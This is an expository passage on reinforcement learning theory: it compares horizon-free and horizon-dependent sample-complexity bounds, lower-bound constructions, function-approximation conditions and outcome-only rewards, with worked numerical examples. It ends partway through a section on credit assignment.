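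Zhang, Ji and Du collect such a sample by dividing each exploratory episode in two. The agent uses about S/(S + 1) of the steps to reach a pair it knows too little about and the rest to visit that pair as often as it can. Shortening the search loses little, because searching for the full episode would raise the best chance of reaching the pair by at most a factor of S². Li and colleagues' comparison of different horizons involved a factor exponential in S.

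Stationary policies are again enough for collecting data, but now they lose only a factor of order S compared with the best policy of any kind. The agent can also plan these policies using an imperfect model. If every transition probability is correct to within a factor e^±η, the value of a stationary policy is correct to within a factor e^±4Sη. With ten states and probabilities accurate to 0.1%, the predicted value is off by at most about 4%, whether the episode has a thousand steps or a billion. This result replaces the simulation lemma, in which the errors grew with H.

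This kind of accuracy is hard to achieve for rare events, so the algorithm treats a transition as known only after 256 · S² · ln(1/δ) observations, which is about 77,000 for ten states and δ = 0.05. It leaves rarer transitions out of the model by redirecting them to an artificial end state. It deliberately explores those that the agent has a realistic chance of encountering, and leaving out the rest has little effect.

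The exploration stage lasts about √(S⁹A³K) episodes, and the agent may earn nothing in any of them. This determines the regret, which is of order √(S⁹A³K), and the sample complexity, which is of order

S⁹A³/ε²

episodes. H appears in neither, not even in the logarithms. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, because the agent can compute its stationary policies from a related problem in which later rewards count for less, instead of searching through all of them.

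### Values that can only fall

Zhang, Ji and Du's 2022 bound was still far above the SA/ε² of a contextual bandit. Li and Yang (2023) reduced the bound to S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues removed the remaining factor of S from the leading term.

They explain why this factor is hard to avoid even for an agent that has enough initial data and already knows the value of every state at every step. The agent uses one set of estimated transition probabilities at all H steps, but the values of the next states differ from step to step. The same estimates must therefore give accurate averages for up to H different lists of values. Treating these as H separate tests in the proof introduces a factor of log H, while requiring the estimates to be accurate for every possible list of values introduces a factor of S.

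Zhou and colleagues noticed that the values in the lists never rise as the episode goes on. Rewards are never negative, so a state is worth at least as much with 500 steps left as with 499. If we round the values down to multiples of 0.01, each state's value can drop at most 100 times. With ten states, there are at most 1,000 drops and therefore at most 1,001 different lists, even if the episode has a trillion steps. The proof only needs to test the estimates against these lists.

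Plain rounding would invalidate the variance argument because it can magnify small differences between values. Two next states worth 0.3499 and 0.3501 are practically equal, but they round down to 0.34 and 0.35. This makes the difference 50 times as large and the variance 2,500 times as large. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only values well away from the average value of the next states, and handle values near the average separately.

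For values near the average, the proof uses the cruder method, which introduces a factor of S, but the variance from these values is small enough to cancel it. The total size of the unexpected rises and falls in the best values during an episode is at most 2S on average, whatever the horizon. With a grid width of 1/S², this limits the variance from the near-average values to about 10/S per episode, and multiplying by S leaves a constant.

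They also removed the separate exploration stage. The agent plans for slightly less than the full episode and reserves the last part. If it reaches a poorly known pair while following the plan, it uses the rest of the episode to collect data there. Otherwise it finishes the plan and acts at random in the reserved steps. Reserving these steps lowers the achievable value only slightly. If we divide an episode with ten states into 1,010 equal blocks, the best value for all 1,010 is at most 1% higher than the best value for the first 1,009.

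The resulting regret is of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, and the sample complexity is of order

SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε

episodes, up to logarithms of S, A, K (or 1/ε) and 1/δ. The leading term is that of a contextual bandit, and H appears nowhere.

### How many episodes is that?

The table gives the value of each formula for ten states, five actions and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithms. The value for Li and colleagues' formula is calculated with the unknown constant in the exponent set to 1.

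| Result | Episodes | Leading term | Burn-in term | Remaining dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 6 × 10^10 | none | log³H |
| Zhang, Ji and Du, MVP | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 5,000 | 5,000 | powers of log H |
| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | 10^22 | none | none |
| Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 1.25 × 10^13 | none | none |
| Li and Yang, 2023 | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | 50,000 | 1.25 × 10^12 | none |
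| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 5,000 | 1.25 × 10^11 | none |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | 5,000 | none | none |

Zhou and colleagues' burn-in term is 25 million times their leading term. The leading term exceeds the burn-in term only when ε is below 1/(S⁷A²), which is 4 × 10^-9 in this example. Reaching that accuracy would take about 3 × 10^18 episodes.

MVP has the better guarantee for any horizon that could occur in practice. If its bound contains one factor of log H, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, that factor is about 7 for a thousand steps and 14 for a million. For MVP's 10,000 episodes to grow to 1.25 × 10^11, log H would have to reach 12.5 million, and H would have more than five million digits. The work after MVP settles the theoretical question of whether the number of episodes must grow at all as H goes to infinity. The practical gain came earlier, when MVP replaced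 the powers of H in the burn-in term with logarithms.

Nobody knows how large the burn-in term has to be. MVP's S²A/ε term doesn't occur when the learner can query any state directly, and Zhang, Ji and Du left its removal as an open problem. Zhou and colleagues ask whether their term can be reduced or removed, which would make tabular reinforcement learning no harder than a contextual bandit at any accuracy. They also suggest trying to prove the opposite, for example that every algorithm must incur regret of at least S^(1+α)A for some α > 0. Such a proof would show that reinforcement learning is harder than contextual bandits because of the number of states, not the horizon.

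### What the theorems assume

All of these results are for tabular problems in which the agent always sees its current state. They hold S fixed while H grows, which is natural for a robot that repeats the same motion for longer, but less so for a task that keeps leading to new situations. Doubling the number of states multiplies MVP's burn-in term by 4 and Zhou and colleagues' by 256. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended horizon-free bounds to some problems with too many states to list.

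Rewards must also be non-negative and sum to at most 1 in every possible episode. Li and colleagues prove that if an agent can visit a state-action pair twice in one episode, and H is at least S, the reward for that pair is at most 2S/H. With a larger reward, the agent could repeat a loop through that pair and collect more than 1 in total. For ten states and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.02, so any larger reward must come from a state-action pair that the agent can visit at most once per episode. Negative rewards can make a state's value rise as the end of the episode approaches, and Zhou and colleagues' rounding argument requires that values never rise.

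The horizon-free algorithms of 2022 and 2026 assume the reward function is known, so the agent only has to learn the transitions. Zhou and colleagues remark that learning the rewards is not a main obstacle. MVP supports this for tabular problems, since it also learns the rewards and accounts for their uncertainty with a single term in its bonus.

The transition probabilities must also be the same at every step, because all these algorithms pool their observations of each state-action pair across the whole episode. Without that pooling, the H observations in an episode no longer cancel the factor of H in the number of observations required for each pair, and the number of episodes again grows in proportion to H.

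## When must the number of episodes grow in proportion to the horizon?

When the transitions may differ from step to step, as in the maze where a caretaker mops the floor on a schedule, an agent can't pool its observations from different steps of an episode. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved a lower bound of SAH/ε² episodes for such problems on the common scale, compared with SA/ε² for time-homogeneous ones.

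With ten states, five actions, ε = 0.1 and H = 1,000, the two formulas give 5,000,000 and 5,000 episodes, ignoring constants. Doubling the horizon doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured the first formula, SAH/ε², for time-homogeneous problems, but it is the correct rate for a different class of problems.

### An action that works at only one moment

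The proof uses a family of problems, each with one hidden useful action. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay or leave at every step. If it leaves, it reaches a fork, where each of five actions leads to a different room. In that room it picks one of five actions, which takes it to a good state or a bad state with probability 1/2 each. The agent stays there until the episode ends, and only the good state gives reward. The problem so far has nine states, and the tenth can be a copy of the bad one.

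In one of the five rooms, one action is better than a coin toss, but only at one step. For example, action 3 in room 2 might lead to the good state with probability 0.7 at step 412, but with probability 0.5 at steps 411 and 413.

In the original construction, the good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after the agent's last chance to leave the waiting state, so waiting does not reduce the total reward. When total reward is bounded, the good state can instead give a single reward of 1 at the end. The best policy then gets an expected reward of 0.7, and a policy that never hits the right combination gets 0.5. To come within 0.1 of the best, a policy must hit that combination at least half the time.

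With 25 room-action pairs and nearly 1,000 possible moments to act, the agent has about 25,000 candidates to choose from. In larger trees of rooms, the number of candidates is of order HSA. The problem is a bandit with that many arms, one of which has a slightly higher average reward. If the useful action worked at every step, the agent would have no reason to wait and only 25 candidates would remain. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues recover the time-homogeneous lower bound by deleting the waiting state.

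The agent passes through the rooms only once per episode, so each episode tests one candidate. It learns nothing from the other steps, which it spends waiting either to leave or for the episode to end.

### Telling two nearly identical problems apart

To count the tests, the proof compares each of these problems with a reference problem in which every candidate is a fair coin toss. The two differ in a single probability, so the agent can tell them apart only by trying that candidate. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much evidence one try provides on average. For coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, it is about 0.087. In general it is roughly proportional to ε², so each candidate needs a number of tries proportional to 1/ε².

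A reliable algorithm must settle on the useful candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. In the reference problem it can't settle on every candidate, because no policy can hit each of two candidates more than half the time. So for nearly every candidate, the algorithm's final choice must depend on whether it faces the reference problem or the one where that candidate is useful. With δ = 0.05, this takes about 2.3 units of evidence, or 26 tries.

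Trying 25,000 candidates 26 times each takes about 660,000 episodes. If the useful action works at every step, there are only 25 candidates, and the same calculation gives about 630 episodes. These figures are lower than 5,000,000 and 5,000 because they include the constants, but their ratio is still about 1,000.

The same family of problems gives a lower bound on regret of order √(SAHK) after K episodes, on the common scale, once K is at least SAH. Jin and colleagues stated this rate in 2018 but only sketched a proof. A tree with many more states would make the task harder still, and this idea leads to the exponential lower bounds for problems with too many states to list.

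### Algorithms that reach the bound

Several algorithms attain SAH/ε² at high enough accuracy, but most have large burn-in terms. The table gives Zhang, Chen and colleagues' figures for how many episodes each algorithm needs before its regret bound matches the lower bound, omitting constants and logarithms. UCBMQ is a form of Q-learning, and the other algorithms appeared in earlier sections.

| Algorithm | Episodes before the bound is optimal | With S = 10, A = 5, H = 1,000 |
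|---|---|---|
| ORLC | S³AH⁵ | 5 × 10^18 |
| UCBMQ | SAH⁵ | 5 × 10^16 |
| EULER | S²AH³(√S + √H) | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| UCBVI | S³AH³ | 5 × 10^12 |
| MVP, original version | S³AH | 5 × 10^6 |
| MVP, revised version | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the result of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who proved that a modified MVP needs SAH/ε² episodes at every accuracy, up to logarithmic factors. For ten states the gain is small, because the original version already matches the lower bound at ε = 0.1. With 1,000 states, the original version's bound becomes optimal only after 5 × 10^12 episodes, while the lower bound rules out useful guarantees only below about 5 million episodes.

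The difficulty was again that the agent estimates the transitions and the values of the next states from the same data. Earlier proofs handled this, but their bounds had extra factors of S. The revised MVP updates its estimate for a combination of state, action and step only when the number of visits to that combination reaches a power of two, and it then uses only the newer half of the observations. Each estimate therefore changes at most about log₂K times, which leaves few enough patterns of updates for the proof to treat each one separately. Within one pattern, the values for later steps come from data gathered at later steps, so they are independent of the estimated transitions at the current step.

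That separation fails in time-homogeneous problems, where the same observations can be used for every step. As a result, theorists have settled the sample complexity of time-inhomogeneous problems at every accuracy, but the bound for time-homogeneous problems, which need fewer episodes, still has an unexplained burn-in term.

The logarithmic factors are large here, because the regret bound contains the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. In the example with ten states, with δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, it takes about 8 trillion episodes before the guarantee is better than losing all the reward in every episode. The theorem shows how the required number of episodes scales with S, A and H, but it can't be used to choose how many episodes to run.

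### Counting what the agent has to learn

The number of episodes can grow with H even when nothing in the environment is random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe such an environment, a chain in which one of the A actions at each step is correct and earns a reward. Any other action sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The correct action may differ from step to step, as in a password with H characters where the system rejects the entry at the first wrong character.

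With five actions, the agent fails about twice on average before it finds the correct one at a given step. Learning 1,000 steps therefore takes about 2,000 episodes, and learning enough to earn half the reward takes about 1,000. With several such chains side by side, learning takes on the order of SAH episodes. If the same action were correct at every step of a chain, about two failures on average would be enough to learn the whole chain.

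An agent must test each unknown more often when there is more noise, and a longer task has more unknowns. Both effects appear in the regret bound of Zhang, Chen and colleagues for problems with little randomness, which on the common scale is of order √(SAHKv) + SAH, where v measures the variance of the total reward. If v is zero, only SAH remains, which is roughly the regret from trying every action once in every state at every step.

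The time-homogeneous formula, SA/ε², also gives the right answer for a time-inhomogeneous problem if we count each pair of a time step and a situation as a separate state, as *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) does. Ten situations and 1,000 steps then make 10,000 states, and the formula gives the same five million episodes as SAH/ε² did with S = 10. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute the unavoidable factor of √H in regret to the number of degrees of freedom, which grows linearly with H. A horizon-free bound still holds for such a problem, but S is now proportional to H, so the burn-in term in Zhou and colleagues' bound, S⁸A³, would grow with the eighth power of H.

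The same count of unknowns applies when the agent must explore before it knows the goal. In *reward-free exploration*, the agent gathers data without seeing rewards, then must find a good policy for whatever reward function someone chooses. It therefore needs the probability of every next state, which multiplies the number of unknowns by S. The known lower bound for time-homogeneous problems was S²AH²/ε² episodes with rewards of up to 1 per step. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that S²AH³/ε² episodes are necessary when transitions may differ between steps, which matches the best algorithms up to logarithmic factors. If the reward comes from a known list of moderate length, SAH³/ε² episodes are enough at high accuracy. In both settings, letting the transitions vary with the step multiplies the number of episodes by H.

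Judging a single policy from recorded data is an exception. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the lower bounds for this problem are the same whether or not the transitions vary with the step, and suggests that errors from separately estimated steps do not accumulate. The task with 100 actions that each succeed with probability 0.999 shows how this can happen. With 1,000 recorded episodes, pooling all the steps gives 100,000 observations and a typical error of 0.0001, but the same error applies to all 100 steps and adds up to 0.01. Estimating each step separately gives only 1,000 observations per step and a typical error of 0.001, but these 100 errors are independent and partly cancel, so their sum is also about 0.01.

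The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the horizon H only when the unknowns affect a choice. An analyst can evaluate a single policy by averaging the final scores of episodes that used it, without learning anything about the individual steps. An agent looking for the best policy has to rule out alternatives at each step, which produces the factor of H.

### Which tasks repeat themselves?

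A walking robot's 900th stride follows the same physics as its third, so the horizon-free bounds are the relevant ones. They remain relevant if the task has a deadline, because a deadline affects the best policy but not the transitions.

A rocket behaves differently at each step of a launch because it gets lighter, the air gets thinner and empty stages drop away. An engineer can make the problem time-homogeneous by including mass and altitude in the state, since the laws of motion stay the same. But this doesn't reduce the number of unknowns for a tabular learner, which still has to learn about each combination of mass, altitude and speed. Whether the number of episodes must grow with the horizon depends on how often the same situation recurs.

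Many long tasks fall between these extremes because they consist of phases. Building a house, for example, has four phases (foundations, walls, roof and fittings), each with a lot of repetition. Suppose each phase has ten situations of its own, and the agent can see which phase it is in. The task then has 40 states, and SA/ε² gives 20,000 episodes for five actions and ε = 0.1. If each of 1,000 steps were a separate phase with ten situations, the figure would be five million. On this reading, the number of episodes grows with the number of phases, and making each phase longer does not change the leading term.

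Prior knowledge can reduce the count even when every stage is different. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies tasks in which the agent knows how its own state changes, and only some outside input is random. For example, a shop that restocks every morning knows that tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the delivery minus the sales. With up to 100 items in stock and up to 100 on order, there are about 10,000 combinations to consider each day. But if demand is never more than 20 items, the shop only has to learn the probabilities of 21 levels of demand. Once it has seen a day's demand, it can also work out what every other order would have earned. If demand changes with the season, the shop has more probabilities to learn over the year, but still only 21 for each day.

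The lower bound also requires that the environment can change arbitrarily from one step to the next. If it instead changes gradually, as a wet floor does when it dries, an agent that knows this can combine observations from neighbouring steps and no longer has to handle the hidden-moment problem.

An agent repairing a large piece of software may open files, read error messages and run tests hundreds of times, but it almost never sees the same text on the screen twice. A tabular method treats each new screen as a new state, however closely it resembles an earlier one, so the number of states grows with the length of the task. Whether the agent can learn from fewer episodes then depends on how well it can apply what it learned on one screen to another.

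## What happens when there are too many states to list?

If an agent almost never sees the same situation twice, only the whole history of the episode is sure to contain everything relevant, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the episode's length. With two choices per step, 40 steps lead to 2^40 histories, or about 10^12. If each history counts as a state, then S = 2^40. For A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the two terms in the horizon-free bound of Zhou and colleagues, SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε, are about 2 × 10^14 and 10^98 episodes.

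*Function approximation* replaces the table of values with a formula, such as a neural network, that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. This lets an agent apply what it learned in one state to others. Theorists have asked which regularities in a task make such a formula sufficient, and several natural candidates have proved too weak.

### A combination lock

A lock has 20 positions, and at each position the agent presses one of four buttons, only one of which is right. A wrong press jams the lock for the rest of the episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it gets all 20 presses right. This is the password chain from the previous section, except that the agent gets no reward before the end.

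Random presses open the lock on average once in 4^20 episodes, or about 10^12. If the agent can observe its position and whether the lock has jammed, it can repeat the presses that have already worked, try a new button at the first unsolved position, and rule that button out if the lock jams. There are 80 combinations of position and button, so 80 episodes are always enough, and the agent needs about 31 on average.

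If the agent sees nothing until the end, each episode tests one of the 10^12 combinations, and no strategy beats trying them one after another. The two locks have the same horizon, buttons and reward, and differ only in what the agent can observe.

There are also cases in between. If the agent learns after every fifth press whether the lock has jammed, it has to search four groups of 1,024 combinations, which takes at most 4,096 episodes. Or suppose that after every press, a lamp lights with probability 0.6 if the lock still works and 0.4 if it has jammed. Repeating each of the 80 tests about 370 times is then enough to get all of them right with 95% probability, which takes about 30,000 episodes in total.

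| What the agent sees | 10 positions | 20 positions | 40 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its position, after every press | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Whether the lock has jammed, after every fifth press | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| A flickering lamp, after every press | 13,000 | 30,000 | 65,000 |
| Nothing until the end | 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^24 |

### When the agent can't see the state

A task with hidden states is a *partially observable* Markov decision process. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* that such tasks can require on the order of A^H/ε² episodes, even with only 2H hidden states and no randomness in the transitions. As with the blind lock, the agent gets essentially no feedback along the way and has to consider each of the A^H paths separately.

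The bound holds even if the agent only has to match the best policy in a given list of A^H *reactive* policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. It also holds if the agent instead has a list of A^H functions, one of which gives the exact value of every action after every history. In ordinary supervised learning, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the lock with 20 positions, that logarithm is only 28.

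The two kinds of help can be combined. Suppose the best action values depend only on the current observation, a function on the agent's list gives them correctly, and the transitions are deterministic. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm can then find a near-optimal policy in about MA²H⁶ log N/ε³ episodes, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and N is the number of functions on the list. A robot whose camera images always reveal its location would fit this description, even if it never sees the same image twice.

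The number of episodes can be large even when it grows polynomially. With M = 2, A = 4, N = 4^H and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10^13 episodes for H = 20, while A^H/ε² is about 10^14. The advantage becomes large only on longer tasks. For H = 40, the two figures are 7 × 10^15 and 10^26.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) allows observations that only partly reveal the state, but requires different mixtures of hidden states to produce different mixtures of observations. The condition is stated using a table for each step, with one column per hidden state that lists the probability of each observation in that state. The *smallest singular value* of this table must be at least some α > 0, where α measures how far apart the mixtures of observations are.

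For the flickering lamp, the columns are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and α is 0.2. If the lamp's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, α falls to 0.02, and the strategy above needs 100 times as many episodes, about 3 million. If they are both 0.5, α is zero and the lamp is useless.

Under this condition, the number of samples is polynomial in H, S, A, 1/α and the number of possible observations, and proportional to 1/ε². Without it, Jin and colleagues show that a task with a handful of states and observations can require on the order of A^(H−1) samples. Their general algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation, since finding the best policy is hard even when the agent knows all the probabilities. If the transitions are deterministic, a fast algorithm exists, and it requires only that any two hidden states differ in how often they produce at least one observation.

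### When the agent has good features

In a second line of work, the agent sees the full state and also receives d numbers, called *features*, for every state and action. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, much as we might estimate a house's price from its size, age and distance to the station. The agent only has to learn the d weights. In ordinary regression, the amount of data needed would depend on d, not on the number of houses.

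Du, Kakade and colleagues showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this can fail if the weighted sum is only approximately right. Their example is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step and only one leaf gives a reward. Each branch has a feature vector that is nearly perpendicular to the others. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. For a tree with 40 choices and an error of at most 0.1, about 45,000 features are enough.

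At each level of the tree, we can use the feature vector of the branch that leads to the reward as the weights. The weighted sum is then 1 for that branch and within 0.1 of zero for all the others. With suitable scaling, the same weights predict the value of every policy to within 0.1. But an agent that hasn't yet found the reward has seen only zeros, and because the formula may be off by 0.1, it can't infer from those zeros which of the remaining leaves to try. It needs about 10^12 episodes, even if it knows the whole tree in advance.

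Wen and Van Roy proved that if the transitions and rewards are deterministic and the best action values are exactly linear in d features, an agent needs to make at most d bad choices. With 45,000 features, that is at most 45,000 bad choices, but an error of 0.1 in the linear formula can raise the number of episodes needed to 10^12.

Randomness can also remove the benefit of an exact formula. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) constructed tasks in which only the last reward is random. The difference in value between the best action and the others shrinks exponentially towards the end of the episode, so the noise in that reward hides it. The number of samples needed is exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even if the agent has a *simulator* that lets it try any action in any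 state.

Learning can take exponentially many samples even without these tiny differences between actions. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, built tasks in which the best action is always better by a fixed amount. Each move ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least 1/2, so fewer than one episode in 10^12 survives 40 moves. The agent can learn which action is best only by happening to choose it, out of exponentially many, or by surviving to the last step. A simulator that can restart from any state would let the agent start at the last step, reducing the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial.

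Both constructions use an exponential number of actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that about √H or d^(1/4) actions, whichever is smaller, are enough for an exponential lower bound. For a fixed number of actions A, it also gives a method for several of these settings that needs a number of samples polynomial in (dH/ε)^A. When dH/ε is 10,000, (dH/ε)^A is 10^8 for two actions and 10^40 for ten.

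A choice among many actions can be broken into a series of yes-or-no choices, much as a language model builds a long message one token at a time. But the agent would then need features for the half-finished actions, and Weisz and colleagues point out that their lower bound rules out any general way of constructing suitable ones.

A stronger assumption is that the features give the exact value of every policy, not just the best one. Under this assumption, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs no simulator and runs with a practical amount of computation. It works when transitions are deterministic, though the starting state and rewards may be random.

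The main difficulty is that recorded rewards go out of date when the policy changes. Earlier algorithms returned to the same state in a simulator and collected new data. Frozen Policy Iteration instead freezes its choice in a state once it has enough data about every action there. After each episode, it finds the last step at which the agent took an action it had too little data about, and records the total reward from that step onwards. This record stays valid because all the later choices are already frozen.

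On the common scale, this algorithm needs about d²H⁴/ε² episodes. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 1.6 billion episodes at H = 20 and 16 times as many at H = 40. This growth is still far from horizon-free, but it is not exponential.

### Competing with a list of policies

We can also drop all assumptions about values and ask only that the agent do about as well as the best policy in a given class. Random play makes this possible for any number of states. A random episode matches a given policy's choices with probability A^(−H), and when it does, it is equivalent to an episode played by that policy. About A^H log(N)/ε² episodes are therefore enough to evaluate all N policies in the class from the same data.

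Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed methods whose sample complexity grows exponentially with H but does not depend on the number of states, S. They also proved that when the number of states is unlimited, choosing even a single good action can require on the order of A^H simulator queries. An agent can therefore replace a factor of S with a factor of A^H, which helps only on short tasks.

Learning may need fewer samples when the class of policies is small or simple. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the *spanning capacity* of a class, which is roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can together reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. With a simulator, a class is learnable in every environment exactly when its spanning capacity is bounded. Without one, some such classes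 still require more than polynomially many samples, but learning is efficient if the class also has what Jia and colleagues call a sunflower structure.

### Bellman rank and coverability

Other conditions describe how varied the situations are that the candidate policies lead to. One of them is *Bellman rank*, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017. We can check a candidate function for the best action values, because the value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The average violation of this rule depends on the function and on the policy that brought the agent to the current step. These averages form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each function. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others as weighted sums.

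For the visible lock, the Bellman rank is at most 2, because the earlier presses matter only through the probability that they jammed the lock. If a task has millions of possible images but only M underlying states, and each image reveals its state, the rank is at most M. When the rank is small, the agent can detect a wrong function's errors using a limited number of policies. Du and colleagues list a small Bellman rank among the conditions that allow learning from polynomially many samples, but note that the general algorithm is not computationally efficient.

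*Coverability* measures how well a single data set could cover everything that the policies in a class might do. At each step, we look for a distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy's probability of visiting a pair is more than C times the probability the distribution gives that pair. The coverability coefficient is the smallest C that works at every step. The visible lock has at most eight pairs per step, so a uniform distribution works with C = 8. In the tree with 40 choices, each of the 2^40 leaves is reached with certainty by some policy, so the distribution must give every leaf a probability of at least 1/C. These probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so C is at least 2^40.

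The coefficient can be small even in a huge environment if the class of policies is small. If we average the distributions of all the policies in a class of 1,000, no policy visits any pair more than 1,000 times as often as the average does, whatever the horizon or the number of states.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about CdH³/ε² episodes when the total reward is at most 1. Here d measures the complexity of the functions the agent uses to represent values and rewards. With C = 8, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 64 million episodes for H = 20 and 8 trillion for H = 1,000. The agent doesn't need to know the covering distribution in advance.

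It does need functions that satisfy *Bellman completeness*, which means that working back one step from any value function the agent can represent must give another function it can represent. Ke and colleagues point out that adding features can destroy this property, so a larger neural network isn't automatically safer. Chen and colleagues don't need Bellman completeness when transitions are deterministic.

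### Horizon-free results beyond tables

The tabular arguments depend on reusing the same unknown probabilities at every step. A *linear mixture model* keeps this property in environments with too many states to list. The agent knows d possible models of the environment, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. A warehouse robot might have separate simulators for dry, dusty and wet floors, and only have to learn how to weight them. Every move anywhere in the building then provides information about the same three weights.

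Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have extended the reduced dependence on H to linear mixture models, but a logarithm of H remains. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reports that the logarithm also remains in other results with linear function approximation. The same work removes it for agents that learn from recorded data and have a finite list of possible transition models. These agents only need to fit a model to the data and plan with it. The work also cites a horizon-free analysis of agents that explore for themselves, which applies when the *eluder dimension* is small. That dimension is roughly the number of times an agent can predict a new observation badly even though its predictions fit everything it has seen before.

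A finite list of models can make the horizon irrelevant. Suppose the list contains M models, including the true one, and the agent picks the model that gives the recorded episodes the highest probability. After n episodes played with one policy, the chosen model predicts the value of that policy to within √(2 ln(M/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million models, δ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, about 3,400 episodes are enough. The horizon H doesn't appear in this bound because the calculation treats each episode as one observation. To predict the values of other policies, the agent also needs data that cover the behavior of those policies.

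If each of 1,000 steps could follow a different one of the million models, the number of episodes would rise to 2.8 million. It would grow linearly with the horizon, as it does in time-inhomogeneous tabular problems.

The logarithm can also be large for a single model that applies at every step. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the formula gives about 2 trillion episodes, however short the task is. Networks can often learn from much less data than their parameter count suggests, but this calculation doesn't explain why.

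### Which conditions could hold for an agent that works with text?

When a language model writes an answer without using tools, the transitions are known exactly, because each token is added to the text. Only the score is unknown. The same is true in the tree of Du and colleagues, which has far fewer branches at each step. Their lower bound applies if the model's internal features predict the score only approximately, which is probably the most we can expect from a neural network. They also show that almost any choice of features allows a hard task of this kind. But these tasks are harder than many real ones, because they give no credit for answers that are nearly right and the features don't indicate which answers are close.

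Agents that use tools receive more information along the way. A compiler error or a failed test often shows a coding agent that something has gone wrong, as the lamp does in the lock example. Informative observations are therefore plausible for work with frequent checks, but less so for a research project in which a bad assumption on the first day only shows up in the final result. The condition of Jin and colleagues must hold at every step, so a single stretch without feedback would violate it. The lock with a check after every fifth press suggests that the effect of such a stretch may be limited, since the number of samples needed there is exponential only in the distance between checks.

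Coding environments may also have nearly deterministic transitions. The same command in the same copy of a project usually produces the same result, and the randomness comes mainly from which task the agent receives. Engineers can also save the state of such an environment and restart from it, which gives the agent some of the advantages of a simulator. A negotiation with a person or a website that changes during the day has neither property. Some theorems that use these properties, such as that of Ke and colleagues, also require values that are exactly linear in known features, which would be hard to verify for text. Others don't require linearity. For deterministic transitions, the result of Chen and colleagues requires a small coverability coefficient and a set of functions that contains a good approximation to the true values and rewards.

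A low Bellman rank is plausible for routine work such as processing invoices, where thousands of different documents lead to a small number of situations. An open-ended software project has no obvious limit on the number of situations, because new files and decisions keep creating ones that affect later work.

Coverability fails if the agent may consider every possible way of writing a long text, but it is more plausible if the agent considers only policies that stay close to a pretrained model. If none of these policies is more than 1,000 times as likely as the pretrained model to reach any given text and continue it in a given way, the coverability coefficient is at most 1,000, and the pretrained model's output can serve as the covering distribution.

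## What is lost when only the end of the episode is scored?

If the agent at the combination lock learns only at the end that it has failed, it can't tell which press jammed the lock. It faces the *credit assignment problem* of working out which of its actions were responsible for the result. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a semiconductor wafer that fails its final test after a hundred production steps, any of which may have caused the defect.

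The lock is an extreme case because one wrong press ruins the whole episode. Most of the theory on outcome rewards assumes a milder case, in which the final score is a sum of step rewards that the agent can't see separately. In that case, losing the step rewards often multiplies the sample complexity by only a power of H.

### A hundred choices and one score

Suppose an episode consists of H choices between left and right, one of which is better at each step. The better choice earns 1/H with probability 3/4, and the worse one does so with probability 1/4. The choices don't affect each other. The best policy has a value of 3/4, and tossing a coin at every step has a value of 1/2.

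If the agent sees the reward at every step, each episode gives it a hint about every choice. A reward after going left suggests that left is better, and so does the absence of a reward after going right. Each hint is correct with probability 3/4. An agent that chooses at random and then takes a majority vote for each step needs 37 episodes to get all of 100 choices right with 95% probability. This number grows only like log H, because a longer episode only adds more majority votes that could be wrong.

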